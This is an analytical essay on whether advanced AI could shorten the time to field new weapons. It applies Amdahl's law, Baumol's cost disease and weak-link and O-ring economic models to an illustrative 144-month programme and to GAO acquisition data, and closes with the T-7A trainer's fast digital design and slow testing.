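# Would AI Shorten the Time to Field New Weapons? Amdahl's Law and the Bottleneck Argument

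## The stages of fielding a weapon and the arithmetic of speeding some of them up

Fielding a weapon means taking a military capability from an idea to use by equipped and trained units. For aircraft, missiles and ships, this takes years, and often more than a decade. Some writers expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to shorten the process drastically, in one version to weeks, by doing the research, design and programming that now occupy scarce engineers. The usual reply, called the bottleneck argument, is that AI speeds up only some of the stages, so physical tests, factories and the officials who must approve each step come to determine the total delay. Computer engineers call the exact form of this argument Amdahl's law, which gives the largest speed-up a process can have while part of it stays slow. How much the law proves about weapons depends on how long each stage takes and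 whether the slow stages have to stay slow.

### From a battlefield observation to an equipped unit

Sean Lavelle, a US Navy engineering officer writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, sets out the stages in their usual order. Something soldiers notice in combat suggests an idea. Scientists establish that the underlying physics or chemistry works. Engineers design a system and build prototypes, testers try them out, factories mass-produce the system, and units receive it. His example is the P-51 Mustang, an American fighter of the Second World War. Pilots reported poor range and performance at altitude, engineers fitted a Merlin engine, and the aircraft changed the air war.

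American procedure adds formal approvals between these stages. Milestone A approves work to mature the technology, milestone B approves engineering development, and milestone C approves production, typically at a low rate at first. Developmental tests check whether the system meets its specification, and operational tests check whether real units can use it in realistic conditions. Full-rate production, at the planned volume, needs a further decision after that. Initial operational capability is the date on which a first unit can use the system, and it can come before or after the full-rate decision.

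The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reports each year on how long it takes to field a weapon. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (July 2026) covers 104 of the Pentagon's costliest programmes, worth more than $2.4 trillion. It puts the average cycle time for the major ones, from programme start to initial operational capability, at just over 12 years. The 43 major programmes that have reached that point took an average of 132 months (11 years), and another 17 that have not reached it are forecast to take 149 months (12.4 years). The 12-year figure appears to be the average for the second group, since the average over all 60 programmes would be about 11.4 years. If so, it is a forecast, and probably a low one, because it omits six programmes that have yet to set a new date, most of them after long delays, and GAO expects the average to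 keep rising.

The measure also leaves out work at both ends. Programme start generally means milestone B, or in a few cases milestone A, so the combat observation, the idea and much of the research come before it. Initial operational capability usually means that some units have the system and can operate and maintain it, which leaves out the years a factory may spend on the rest of the order. Fielding in the full sense therefore takes these programmes longer than 12 years. The 132-month average also excludes programmes cancelled before they reach initial capability. The Air Force's acquisition chief recommended cancelling OCX, a ground control system for GPS satellites, after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion. The sample consists of the Pentagon's most expensive purchases, so it is weak evidence of how long a small drone would take to field.

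How long it takes to field a weapon depends a good deal on when the count starts. The Pentagon has a faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, meant to finish within five years. GAO found that 18 of the 40 programmes that took it between 2018 and 2025 began with immature technologies, and many then struggled to deliver anything units could use. The F-15EX, a new version of an old fighter, began with mature technology and reached full-rate production within five years. Only part of that speed is real, because some of the research was done before the count began.

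Programmes told GAO that the reasons for their delays included immature technology, software deficiencies and poor test results. Better engineering could plausibly reduce all three. The dispute is over how much time each stage takes, so a 12-year average for the whole process does not by itself show that test ranges and factories are the obstacle.

### Decades in years, or a queue at the test range

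Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for speed in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects AI companies to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at cognitive work, and soon afterwards superintelligence, which would far exceed them. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers working on military technology, and concludes that a country with them could quickly make decades of progress. To show how much such a lead matters, he cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which he says the American-led coalition had a technological advantage of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. It won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. With superintelligence, he writes, a century of military advances would fit into less than a decade. At that pace,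 twentieth-century armies would have gone from horses and trenches to modern tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later.

He briefly mentions "many frictions" that could slow this down. He takes bottlenecks more seriously in an earlier chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, where he accepts that, in the economy as a whole, automating 70% of something soon makes the other 30% the constraint. But he argues that AI could first take over all of AI research, which is done entirely on computers, and that the resulting superintelligence would then solve robotics and much else. For the physical world he allows "a few years of delay" to cover robotics research, tests that are inherently slower than simulation, and the first robots, which people would have to build before robot factories could take over. He gives no calculation for this estimate.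 The estimate is important to his argument because a weapon is a physical object and the sceptics' case is entirely about its physical stages.

Lavelle starts from a similar premise but has different worries. With AGI, he writes, the tempo of military innovation could shift "from decades to mere weeks", but most of his essay is about what would prevent this. Skilled human thought is now the scarcest input at every stage. Once machines supply it in abundance, the scarce inputs will be laboratories, test ranges, production lines and the networks that carry data back from combat. An AI might propose a new material, but a laboratory has to make and measure it. A factory with a brilliant missile design still has to retool, find raw materials and hire skilled workers, and general-purpose robots remain clumsy at much of that work. Lavelle therefore wants the United States to build test ranges and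 adaptable factories before AGI arrives, and to pay for the factories with steady orders for cheaper weapons that wear out sooner.

This argument leaves unclear whether a test range holds up a programme because other programmes are ahead in the queue or because the tests themselves take a long time, and the difference matters for everything that follows. More ranges would solve the first problem but do much less for the second, because a two-year endurance trial takes two years however many ranges there are, unless the testers can split it among several copies of the weapon. Lavelle writes mostly about capacity, which money can buy, and gives no figures for how long tests take.

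Production also limits a military after its first unit has the weapon, as Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, argues in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In Ukraine, every successful drone has prompted the use of jammers and nets, and well-armed opponents fire so heavily that no system survives long. An army that used AGI well would therefore constantly need to replace its main platforms, and the rate of resupply would limit what the AGI could achieve. Weisiger is arguing against the idea of a quick, decisive advantage, and he grants that the gap between armies that use AI well and those that don't would widen. His argument would be much weaker if AI also sped up the factories, which he does not consider.

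Institutions as well as physical limits can slow governments down. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official for emerging capabilities, told Jordan Schneider in *AGI and the Future of Warfare* that people wrongly equate technical breakthroughs with government adoption. He fears that American companies could lead in AI while bureaucracy, budgeting and relations between Congress and the executive branch hold back the government's use of it.

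### Amdahl's law

None of these writers puts numbers on the stages. The arithmetic for doing so comes from computing. Gene Amdahl, a designer at IBM, argued in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (1967) that computers with many parallel processors would disappoint, because part of every program has to run one step at a time and extra processors can't speed up that part. According to HPCwire's *Compilers and More* (2015), he estimated that this part made up about 40% of the instructions in programs of the day, thought programmers might halve that share but would never cut it to a third of its size, and concluded that the maximum speed-up was between five and seven times.

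The general rule takes a few lines to derive. Suppose a job takes time T, and a share p of that time goes on work that can be made faster by a factor s. The rest of the job still takes (1 − p)T. The improved part now takes pT/s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up S, and T cancels:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Now let s grow without limit. The term p/s shrinks towards zero, and S approaches a ceiling:

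S(max) = 1 / (1 − p)

The serial fraction, 1 − p, is the share of the total time taken by stages that nobody can speed up or overlap. Amdahl's range comes from reducing his 40%. Halving it would leave a serial fraction of 20% and a ceiling of 5 on the speedup, while cutting it to a third would leave about 13% and a ceiling of 7.5. In Saylor Academy's teaching example, 95% of a program can run in parallel, so the ceiling is 20 however many processors it uses. Economists have similar models, known as weak-link and O-ring production models, which deal with output and quality rather than time.

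### An illustrative programme of 144 months

An invented weapon programme has four stages, each of which starts only when the one before it ends: 48 months of design, 42 of testing, 18 of approval and 36 of production. The total is 144 months, or 12 years, chosen to be close to GAO's average. The split between stages is illustrative.

Suppose AI makes design ten times faster. Design falls to 4.8 months and the programme to 100.8, which is 1.43 times faster. Design took a third of the original time, so p is 1/3 and the ceiling is 1.5, because the programme would still last 96 months if design were instantaneous. Most of the benefit comes early. Doubling the speed of design saves 24 months, increasing it to tenfold saves another 19.2, and any further improvement can save only the remaining 4.8. Testing takes as long as before, but its share of the programme rises from 29% to 42%.

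| Illustrative case | Design | Testing | Approval | Production | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stages in series | 48 | 42 | 18 | 36 | 144 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster | 4.8 | 42 | 18 | 36 | 100.8 | 1.43 |
| Production overlaps testing, no AI | 48 | 42 | 18 | 36, during testing | 108 | 1.33 |
| Faster design and overlap | 4.8 | 42 | 18 | 36, during testing | 64.8 | 2.22 |

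The third row involves no AI. Managers start production on the day testing starts, and the 36 months of production fit within the 42 months of testing, so the programme ends after 108 months. The Pentagon calls this overlap concurrency. It saves 36 months here, nearly as much as the tenfold speed-up in design.

Project planners explain the saving with the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps in a project, which sets its shortest possible duration. When every stage runs in series there is only one chain, and a month saved anywhere is a month off the total. Overlapping testing and production creates two chains. Design, testing and approval add up to 108 months, while design, production and approval add up to 102. The first chain is now the critical path and production has six months of slack, so doubling the speed of the factory would save nothing. Cutting testing from 42 months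 to 30 would save only six months rather than twelve, because the chain through production would then be the longer one. The value of speeding up a stage therefore depends on what else is happening at the same time, and the bottleneck can move from one stage to another.

Combining the two changes brings the programme down to 64.8 months, a speed-up of 2.22. Faster design saves the same 43.2 months with or without the overlap, but that is a larger share of 108 months than of 144. An organisation that already overlaps its stages would therefore get proportionally more out of AI than one that does not. The maximum speed-up, reached if design were instantaneous, also rises to 2.4, because production is off the critical path and only the 60 months of testing and approval stay fixed.

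Overlapping the stages carries a risk that the table leaves out. Somebody has to authorise production before the test results are in, so the 18 months of approval determine only whether units may receive weapons the factory has already built. If the tests reveal a fault, those weapons will need refitting. A refit that adds 12 months cuts the saving from 36 months to 24, and one that adds three years eliminates it. Overlap is a gamble that the design is nearly right, and better design tools might improve the odds.

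The same arithmetic shows what the forecasts require. Fitting a century into less than a decade means going more than ten times faster. If that speedup had to come from fielding each weapon sooner, the stages that AI doesn't speed up would have to take less than 14.4 of the 144 months, but approval alone takes 18. To get from 12 years to four weeks, testing, approval and production would all have to fit within those four weeks.

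### What the law assumes

Amdahl's law follows from algebra, but people can dispute whether a weapon programme meets its conditions. The law assumes that the workload is fixed, the stages run in series, and the fast stages do not affect the slow ones.

Amdahl compared the same program on different machines, and this assumption of a fixed workload caused trouble in computing too. Engineers with large parallel computers mostly used them for bigger problems. The sequential housekeeping grew more slowly than the calculation, so the serial fraction shrank and the speed-ups went well past his range. A weapons designer could likewise use AI to design a better weapon instead of producing the same weapon sooner. If AI let a country skip two generations of missile, a programme that still took 100.8 months might deliver something its rivals would not have for another 20 years. Military progress would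 then be much faster with hardly any change in the time to field one weapon, and Amdahl's ceiling would not limit it. This would support part of Aschenbrenner's forecast, but not the part about tank armies being followed by fleets of supersonic fighters a couple of years later, because factories would still have to build the tanks and aircraft.

Designers can also reduce the work in the slow stages by choosing a simpler product, such as a cheap drone with few parts and little to certify. But if AI produces ten promising designs where engineers used to produce one, and the military wants to try them all, the queue at Lavelle's test ranges gets longer.

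The assumption that stages run in series describes current American practice fairly well. In GAO's view, the Pentagon still uses a linear structure, in which officials fix requirements years ahead and programmes pass through sequential milestones. GAO contrasts this with leading companies, which repeat short cycles of modelling, simulation and validation until they have a minimum viable product, the simplest version that customers find worth having, and then improve it. In the illustrative programme, design and testing together take 90 months. If they were split into four equal cycles, a first version would be ready for approval after 22.5 months, or 11.7 with the faster design. Amdahl's law would still apply, since each cycle would contain 10.5 months of testing that AI has not shortened, but approving officials would see a useful, if limited, version much earlier. Some stages must follow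 others under any management style, since no one can flight-test an aircraft before it is built.

The weakest of the three conditions is probably the last, that speeding up design leaves the other stages unchanged. Good simulation might replace some physical tests, a design made with the factory in mind might be quicker to build, and AI might draft the documents needed for approval. If better design work also cuts testing by a third, from 42 months to 28, the programme takes 86.8 months. That is a speed-up of 1.66, above the law's limit of 1.5 for speeding up design alone, because p now includes part of testing as well as design. Faster design can also lengthen testing. A team that finishes its design in five months may send an aircraft to the range with faults that a slower team would have caught, and if fixing them adds 43 months of testing, the whole gain from AI is lost.

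## Economic models of a chain with a slow or unreliable stage

An economy, like a weapon programme, contains some activities that improve quickly and others that hardly improve at all, and economists have modelled this combination since the 1960s. The slow activities absorb a growing share of spending and labour, an effect called the cost disease. Weak-link models measure how far an abundance of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and they include Amdahl's law as a special case. O-ring models deal with unreliable steps instead of slow ones. All of these models concern output and cost, so their results need some translation into months.

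### The cost disease, in money and in months

William Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, tried to explain why schools, theatres and city governments kept getting more expensive even without mismanagement. He distinguished progressive activities, such as manufacturing, where new machines and larger scale raise output per hour of work year after year, from nonprogressive ones, where productivity rises only occasionally. He attributed the difference to the role of labour. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how many hours of work went into it, so the maker can freely reduce them. In teaching or live music, the customer is paying for the labour itself. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of musicians' time, and critics would object to reducing it.

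Workers can move between the two sectors, so wages in both rise together. Suppose wages and manufacturing productivity both grow by 2% a year. The cost of an air conditioner stays flat, because each hour of labor costs more but produces more. The quintet still takes two and a half hours of labor, so its cost rises by 2% a year for as long as manufacturing keeps improving. Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, tested this on American industry data for 1948 to 2001 and found that technologically stagnant sectors had rising relative prices and falling relative output.

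A less famous result in the 1967 paper is closer to the problem of schedules. Suppose the economy insists on keeping the same ratio of concerts to air conditioners. The stagnant sector then has to absorb more and more of the workforce, and its share of all labour is

K·g / (1 + K·g)

Here K is the initial number of workers in the stagnant sector per worker in the progressive sector, and g is the factor by which the progressive sector's productivity has grown since.

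The illustrative 144-month programme fits this formula. Design takes 48 months and the stages that AI leaves alone take 96, so K is 2 and the untouched stages make up 67% of the total. If design becomes ten times faster, g is 10 and their share rises to 20/21, or 95%, which matches 96 months out of 100.8. With the same K and g, output in Baumol's economy rises to 1.43 times its original level, the same as the programme's speedup, and both gains have a ceiling of 1.5. At 2% a year, productivity takes about 115 years to grow tenfold, so people who expect AI to transform design within a few years are in effect predicting a century of cost disease in that time.

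A similar shift happened quickly in computing in the 1970s, when hardware was rapidly getting cheaper. Baumol's *Information Technology and the Service Sector* reports estimates that programming and other work done by hand rose from perhaps 20% of computing budgets to some 80% within the decade. If spending on that work had stayed level, spending on hardware would have had to fall sixteenfold to produce this shift. A forecast of computing costs based only on hardware prices would have been far too low.

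Deciding which stages of a weapon programme resemble the quintet takes some judgement. Baumol's criterion is whether anyone values the labour for itself. Nobody values a missile test for the hours engineers spend on it. The test is done to find out whether the missile works, and a programme would use a cheaper source of the same information if one existed. Baumol allowed for this in music too, where broadcasts and other mass media had become close substitutes for live performance and had raised productivity enormously. Approval looks more like the quintet, since a senior official is required to approve a weapon so that a responsible person thinks about it.

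Baumol's cost disease could make weapons testing more expensive. If AI makes engineers elsewhere more productive and better paid, test ranges will have to raise salaries to keep their staff, and each test will cost more even though it takes no longer. Baumol expected customers to respond to such rises by buying less, as they had with stately homes and hand-made furniture, and he worried about the effect on quality. If weapon programmes buy less testing, soldiers will receive equipment that has not been properly tested.

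He also concluded that growth in the whole economy must slow as labour moves into stagnant activities, and economists have debated this ever since. Nordhaus found that such shifts tended to lower American productivity growth. But according to *Must the Growth Rate Decline*, a Bank of England paper, moving resources into stagnant industries may accompany faster growth. This debate matters less for a single weapon, because a programme needs one design and one adequate set of tests, so the fixed ratio is a reasonable assumption.

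### Weak links and Amdahl's law

An economy can usually shift between activities to some degree, and the elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily. When σ is above 1, enough of one activity can fully replace another. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and a shortage of either limits total output. A weak link is a necessary task that is slow enough to limit output however fast the other tasks become.

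Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a paper that the two Stanford economists still mark as preliminary, use the standard formula for combining tasks. Total output Y depends on the output Yᵢ of each task and a weight αᵢ for its importance:

Y = (Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

With σ below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. If machines supply one task without limit, its Yᵢ goes to infinity, and raising infinity to a negative power gives zero, so that task drops out of the sum. The other terms remain and keep total output finite. Let s be the share of total cost that the task accounted for beforehand. Output then rises by the factor

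(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 1/2, the exponent σ/(1−σ) equals 1 and the factor is 1/(1 − s). This is Amdahl's ceiling, with a share of cost in place of a share of time. At σ = 1/2, output also simplifies to Y = 1 / (Σ αᵢ/Yᵢ). If Yᵢ is the rate at which a stage gets done, then 1/Yᵢ is the time it takes, and the sum adds up the times of the stages, as in a schedule. A finite improvement that makes one task g times more productive multiplies output by 1 / ((1 − s) + s/g), which is the full form of Amdahl's law.

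The table gives the gain from unlimited supply in two cases that Jones and Tonetti consider, software and cognitive work. Software is about 2% of American output. For cognitive work, they take labour's share, about two-thirds of output, and suppose that AI does half of it.

| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software (2%) | Unlimited cognitive work (one-third) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.007 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
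| 0.5 (Amdahl's law) | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |

Design also makes up a third of the illustrative programme, which has the same ceiling of 1.5 as in the table. Economists have to estimate σ, but schedulers can work it out from how the stages are arranged. If stages run one after another, their times add up, which is the σ = 1/2 case. If they overlap completely, only the longer stage counts, which is the limit of the formula as σ falls towards zero. An elasticity above 1/2 would describe a programme in which more of one stage can substitute for another, for instance if more design work and simulation let testers fly fewer sorties. Much of the dispute about AI and weapons is about how far that is possible.

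### How strong the weak links have been

Jones and Tonetti try to measure this in American data, covering private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950, and four industries (computers, motor vehicles, retail and software) from 1987 to 2017. In their model, either people or machines do each task, and firms switch a task to machines once that becomes cheaper. They set σ at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour range from about 0.3 to 0.7, but Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper limits on σ because the estimates also reflect firms' freedom to automate more tasks.

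No official statistics record which tasks machines do, so the two economists asked OpenAI's Deep Research, a research tool built on a language model, to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge, decade by decade, which ones machines had taken over. On this measure, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The economists describe the measurement as "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. Their central estimate is that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If the true rate of automation was half of Deep Research's estimate, that figure falls to 0.1.

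Their most useful result comes from an imaginary economy in which firms kept buying better machines but used them only for the tasks that machines already did in 1950. In that economy, private business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. This figure is also uncertain, since it falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to an impossible 134% if σ is 0.5. The mechanism is more believable than the number. When machines improve but take on no new tasks, the remaining tasks limit growth, and most growth came from machines taking on more tasks. Similarly, a weapon programme that bought ten generations of design software would still take just over 96 months, whereas even a mediocre tool that helped with testing would start to shorten those 96 months.

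To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which ideas improve machines, machines take on more tasks, including research, and the extra output leads to more ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, annual growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. If the whole economy automates as the computer industry has, growth reaches nearly 10% by 2040 and incomes become infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. The estimates are still being revised. In Balsinde's seminar summary of the February version of *Past Automation and Future AI*, machines improve 5% a year faster than people.

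Jones (2026) concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated before the large gains arrive. In his slides for a talk in May 2026, growth in the fast scenario had risen to 13% by 2040. He also asked the audience to imagine a chain of 20 links in which 17 become infinitely strong. If every link has an equal share, the formula with σ at 0.3 makes output 2.3 times larger after 17 links, 2.7 times after 18 and 3.6 times after 19. Output becomes infinite only when all 20 links are infinitely strong. For 17, 18 and 19 links, Amdahl's law gives 6.7, 10 and 20 times.

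The months saved are spread more evenly across the stages than the speed-up ratio suggests. Suppose AI eliminated design from the illustrative programme, then testing, then production. The total would fall from 144 months to 96, then 54, then 18. The speed-up would rise from 1.5 to 2.7 and then to 8, but the successive savings would be 48, 42 and 36 months. A military that wants a missile three years sooner could therefore get it without shortening the last slow stage, though one that wants it in four weeks could not.

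### Faster automation, easier substitution

Critics of these forecasts mostly accept the formula and dispute what goes into it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that in the model a single stock of ideas improves every task in a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would aim their research at whichever task was holding them back. He also thinks the model should let AI research speed up AI research in particular, and should include digital workers, whose number can grow with investment while the human workforce cannot. His other objection is that the model treats people and machines as alternatives within each task, although many people now use AI alongside their own work, which could raise productivity on the tasks people still do. He admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building them.

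Aiming research at the bottleneck should be easier for a defence ministry than for a whole economy, since a ministry could pay for better ways of testing. But American programmes have had strong incentives to shorten testing for decades, and GAO still expects their average time to initial capability to rise. Coey's argument therefore holds only if AI offers something that earlier research money could not buy.

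The blogger who writes as Bayesian Investor thinks automation will arrive sooner than Jones expects. He forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and attributes nearly all of his disagreement with Jones to robots that can do general labour as well as a typical person, which he predicts will arrive around the end of this decade. The data behind the paper end between 2017 and 2023, which he thinks is too early to show the change. His main evidence is the rapid growth in the length of computer tasks that AI can complete, which the evaluation organisation METR tracks, and he claims that the pattern will carry over to physical work. He supports that claim with some research demonstrations of robot dexterity, which are the right kind of evidence but not much against a century of slow automation.

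Bayesian Investor also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the remaining weak links are something other than human labour. For weapons, this is only a partial answer, because capable robots could relieve a shortage of welders or test technicians but would not shorten a two-year endurance trial. He also expects limits such as energy to remain even with capable robots.

Substitution might also be easier than Jones and Tonetti assume. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.75 increases the gain from unlimited cognitive work from 19% to about 240%. The evidence for a low σ comes from decades when machines could not reason about their tasks, and Coey doubts that parameters estimated from that period will hold. Nobody has yet estimated them from an economy with capable AI.

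### O-ring production and the chance of passing a test

So far every stage, however slow, has delivered what it should. Michael Kremer's O-ring model, which dates from 1993, drops that assumption. The name refers to the space shuttle Challenger, as Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts, quoting Jones. Challenger launched in record cold in 1986, the rubber rings that sealed its joints turned brittle and leaked, and the shuttle exploded. In Kremer's model, each step has a quality between 0 and 1, and the quality of the whole is the product of them all:

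Q = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Because the qualities of the parts are multiplied rather than added, a superb engine can't make up for a poor seal, and a single part with zero quality makes the whole product worthless.

If a hypothetical missile has ten subsystems, each with an 87% chance of working in a full test, the chance that all ten work is 0.87 to the tenth power, or about 25%. Perfecting five of them raises it only to 50%, and perfecting nine raises it to 87%. The gain from perfecting one subsystem depends on how reliable the others are. It is 13 percentage points if the other nine never fail, but only about 4 if each of them has an 87% chance of working. Longer chains are much less likely to succeed, as Liang (2026) calculates in *The Novelty Bottleneck* for work that people share with AI. A hundred steps that each succeed 99% of the time all succeed only 36.6% of the time, and at 95% the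 figure is 0.6%. These calculations assume that failures are independent, which is often untrue of hardware, since cold weather can weaken every seal at once.

This gives better design a way to shorten testing without making any test run faster. Suppose each cycle of testing the missile and fixing what failed takes 9 months, and each cycle ends in a pass with chance c. The programme always needs one cycle, and with chance 1 − c it is then back where it started. The expected number of cycles N therefore satisfies

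N = 1 + (1 − c)·N, so N = 1/c

If a weapon has a 1/4 chance of passing each test cycle, testing takes four cycles on average, or 36 months. At 1/2, it takes two cycles, or 18 months. Engineers could raise the chance from 1/4 to 1/2 by eliminating faults in five of the ten subsystems, or by halving the fault rate in all ten, from 13% to about 6.7%. The chance of needing more than six cycles (four and a half years) would fall even more sharply, from 18% to under 2%.

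If those 36 months are part of the 42 months of testing in the illustrative programme, and design is also ten times faster, the whole programme takes 82.8 months. That is a speed-up of 1.74, compared with a ceiling of 1.5 from faster design alone. Better design can shorten testing only so far, because even a flawless missile needs one 9-month test cycle to show that it works.

The calculation also overstates the benefit of better design by assuming that engineers learn nothing from a failed test. If each round of fixes instead adds 1/4 to the pass chance, a missile that starts at 1/4 goes to 1/2, then 3/4, then certainty. Testing then averages about 20 months from a start of 1/4 and 14.6 months from a start of 1/2, so the better design saves a little over five months instead of 18. Real programmes presumably fall somewhere in between. Designers may also use AI to attempt something harder.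 If a more ambitious missile had a pass chance of 1/8 and engineers learned nothing from failed tests, testing would average 72 months.

### Handing over one task, or several together

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) model what happens when machines take over some of the tasks in an O-ring chain. A worker has a fixed amount of time to divide among tasks, so when a machine takes one, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this effect "focus".

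Suppose a test engineer has eight hours for four tasks, a task given h hours has quality h/(h + 1), and the overall quality is the product of the four. Two hours on each task gives a quality of 2/3 per task and 0.20 overall. If a machine takes over one task and matches the engineer's quality of 2/3, the engineer can spend two hours and forty minutes on each of the other three. Their quality rises to 0.73 and the overall quality to 0.26, a 30% improvement even though the machine is no better than the engineer. Even a machine with a quality of 0.52 would improve the result. Once one task is automated, the engineer does the remaining tasks better, so a second machine would need a quality of about 0.60 to improve the result further.

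Gans and Goldfarb conclude from the model that firms may need to automate several tasks together or none, so adoption comes in jumps even while the machines improve smoothly. They also conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because the bottleneck tasks they keep become more valuable. Radiologists may be an example. Jones recalls that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them, but there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job.

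Shifting the time saved by AI to the slow tasks would help most where the same people do both the fast tasks and the slow ones. If AI relieves a missile's engineers of drafting, they can spend longer working out why the last test failed, which raises the chance of passing. Where a separate organisation runs the tests, the time designers save does not automatically help the testers, and a manager would have to move people or money to them.

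The order of the tasks matters as well. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of necessary steps. A person who gives AI a single step has to check the result, but if AI does several adjoining steps in a row, the person has to check only the last one. Adding an adjoining step to the run therefore requires no more checking, but it adds some risk that the run goes wrong. Their example is a data scientist who defines a business question, lets AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft the report, then checks the draft and presents it.

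Checking several AI steps together can justify giving AI a step that, on its own, a person would do faster. Suppose checking takes a person 40 minutes, and a failed run has to be repeated and checked again. A person can do step A in 30 minutes. AI gets it right 85% of the time, so using AI for A alone takes about 47 minutes of checking on average, and the person should keep it. Step B takes a person three hours, and AI gets it right 95% of the time. If the person does A and AI does B, the person spends about 72 minutes on average. If AI does both, with a single check at the end, the run succeeds 81% of the time and the person spends about 50 minutes, so AI should do A as well.

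Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern by combining lists of the tasks in each occupation with human ratings of what AI can do and Anthropic's records of what people use its models for. AI did consecutive steps far more often than would happen by chance. Similar steps were more likely to be done by AI in workflows where it also did the neighbouring steps, and AI did fewer of the steps that suited it when those steps were scattered. One weakness is that a language model supplied the order of tasks within each occupation, so the researchers repeated the analysis on business processes that practitioners had documented in order. The evidence fits the theory, but it covers tasks that people bring to a chatbot, and people may give neighbouring steps to AI together for other reasons, such as that the steps use the same files.

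Design, simulation, drawings, test plans and reports could form a long run of this kind, and the time documents spend waiting for the next person might shrink a good deal. A physical test breaks the run, because AI can't do the next step until the results exist. Mistakes can also cause longer delays than in an office. An office worker who finds a bad report runs the model again, while a fault that slips past the one human check in a missile design may surface on the test range and waste a 9-month cycle. That argues for checking more often than an office would. Under Liang's formula, to keep each stretch of work at least 80% likely to be right, a person has to check every 22 steps if AI is 99% reliable at each step, and every 223 steps if it is 99.9% reliable.

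In the chaining model, better AI may change little for some time, because the best arrangement of work stays the same, and then cross a threshold at which several steps move to AI together. Weak effects on weapon schedules so far would therefore be poor evidence that later effects will be weak, though they would not be evidence that a threshold is near.

### From output to schedules

Economic models weight tasks by cost, and a stage's share of a programme's cost can be very different from its share of the time. If approval were 1% of the cost of a missile, unlimited free approval would raise output by only about 1% at σ = 1/2. In the illustrative programme, approval takes 18 of the 144 months, and removing it would make the programme 14% faster. To apply the economic formulas to schedules, analysts must replace shares of spending with shares of the critical path, which defence accounts don't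 normally report.

In Baumol's model, labour moves into the stagnant sector and output there keeps pace, though overall growth slows. A weapon programme could similarly move designers freed by AI into testing. Like building more ranges, this would shorten the queue for tests but not a test that takes a fixed time. Liang draws a similar distinction for AI-assisted work in general. His version of Amdahl's law covers only human thinking, chiefly the decisions that an AI cannot infer from existing knowledge, and he treats physical experiments and regulatory approval as additional delays. Even if an AI designed the perfect drug in seconds, years of clinical trials would remain.

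The growth forecasts are no reason to think AI will take until 2060 to affect weapons. Jones and Tonetti get decades of delay because nearly every task in the economy, down to kindergarten teaching and rewiring old buildings, has to improve before growth takes off. Fielding a missile depends on far fewer tasks, and a government at war may pay almost anything to speed them up. But as in the economy, any task that stays slow can still hold up the rest.

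Jones also warns that the weak links that slow the benefits of AI may bring its dangers forward, since an attacker has to damage only one link to do great harm. His examples are the financial system and a virology laboratory. Similarly, hackers could add a year to a rival's missile programme by disabling its only test range, or the only factory making its rocket motors, without speeding up any stage of their own programme.

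## The T-7A trainer: fast digital design, slow testing

The T-7A Red Hawk, a two-seat jet in which the US Air Force will train fighter and bomber pilots, is close to a real-world test of the illustrative case in which only design gets faster. Boeing and its Swedish partner Saab developed it on computers in less than three years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *T-7A Red Hawk*. A prototype first flew in December 2016. Nearly ten years later, the Air Force still had no unit that could use the aircraft.

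### What digital engineering changed

Digital engineering means designing and managing a weapon through linked computer models instead of documents. Its clearest effect on the T-7A was in the factory. Assembly workers usually drill holes for fasteners as they fit an aircraft's large parts together. Boeing's suppliers make parts precisely enough to drill the holes beforehand, which removes the manual drilling for tens of thousands of fasteners on each aircraft. In GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023), Boeing officials claimed that the method had cut assembly hours by 80% and raised production quality by 50% on the test aircraft, of which there were only a handful.

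Will Roper, who ran Air Force acquisition from 2018 to 2021, told a reporter for The War Zone's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls* that with shared computer models, engineers could design and test things "faster, cheaper, and greener than the physical universe allows". He proposed a Digital Century Series, named after the fighters that American companies developed in rapid succession in the 1950s. Companies would design aircraft quickly, build them in small batches, retire them early and replace them with improved versions. In 2021 the Air Force began calling the T-7A the eT-7A to mark it as the pathfinder for this approach.

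Promoters expected engineers to find and fix most faults in simulation, so that the T-7A would need much less flight testing and move much sooner from first flight to production. If they had been right, testing would have sped up along with design, and the program would have saved more time than Amdahl's law allows from faster design alone.

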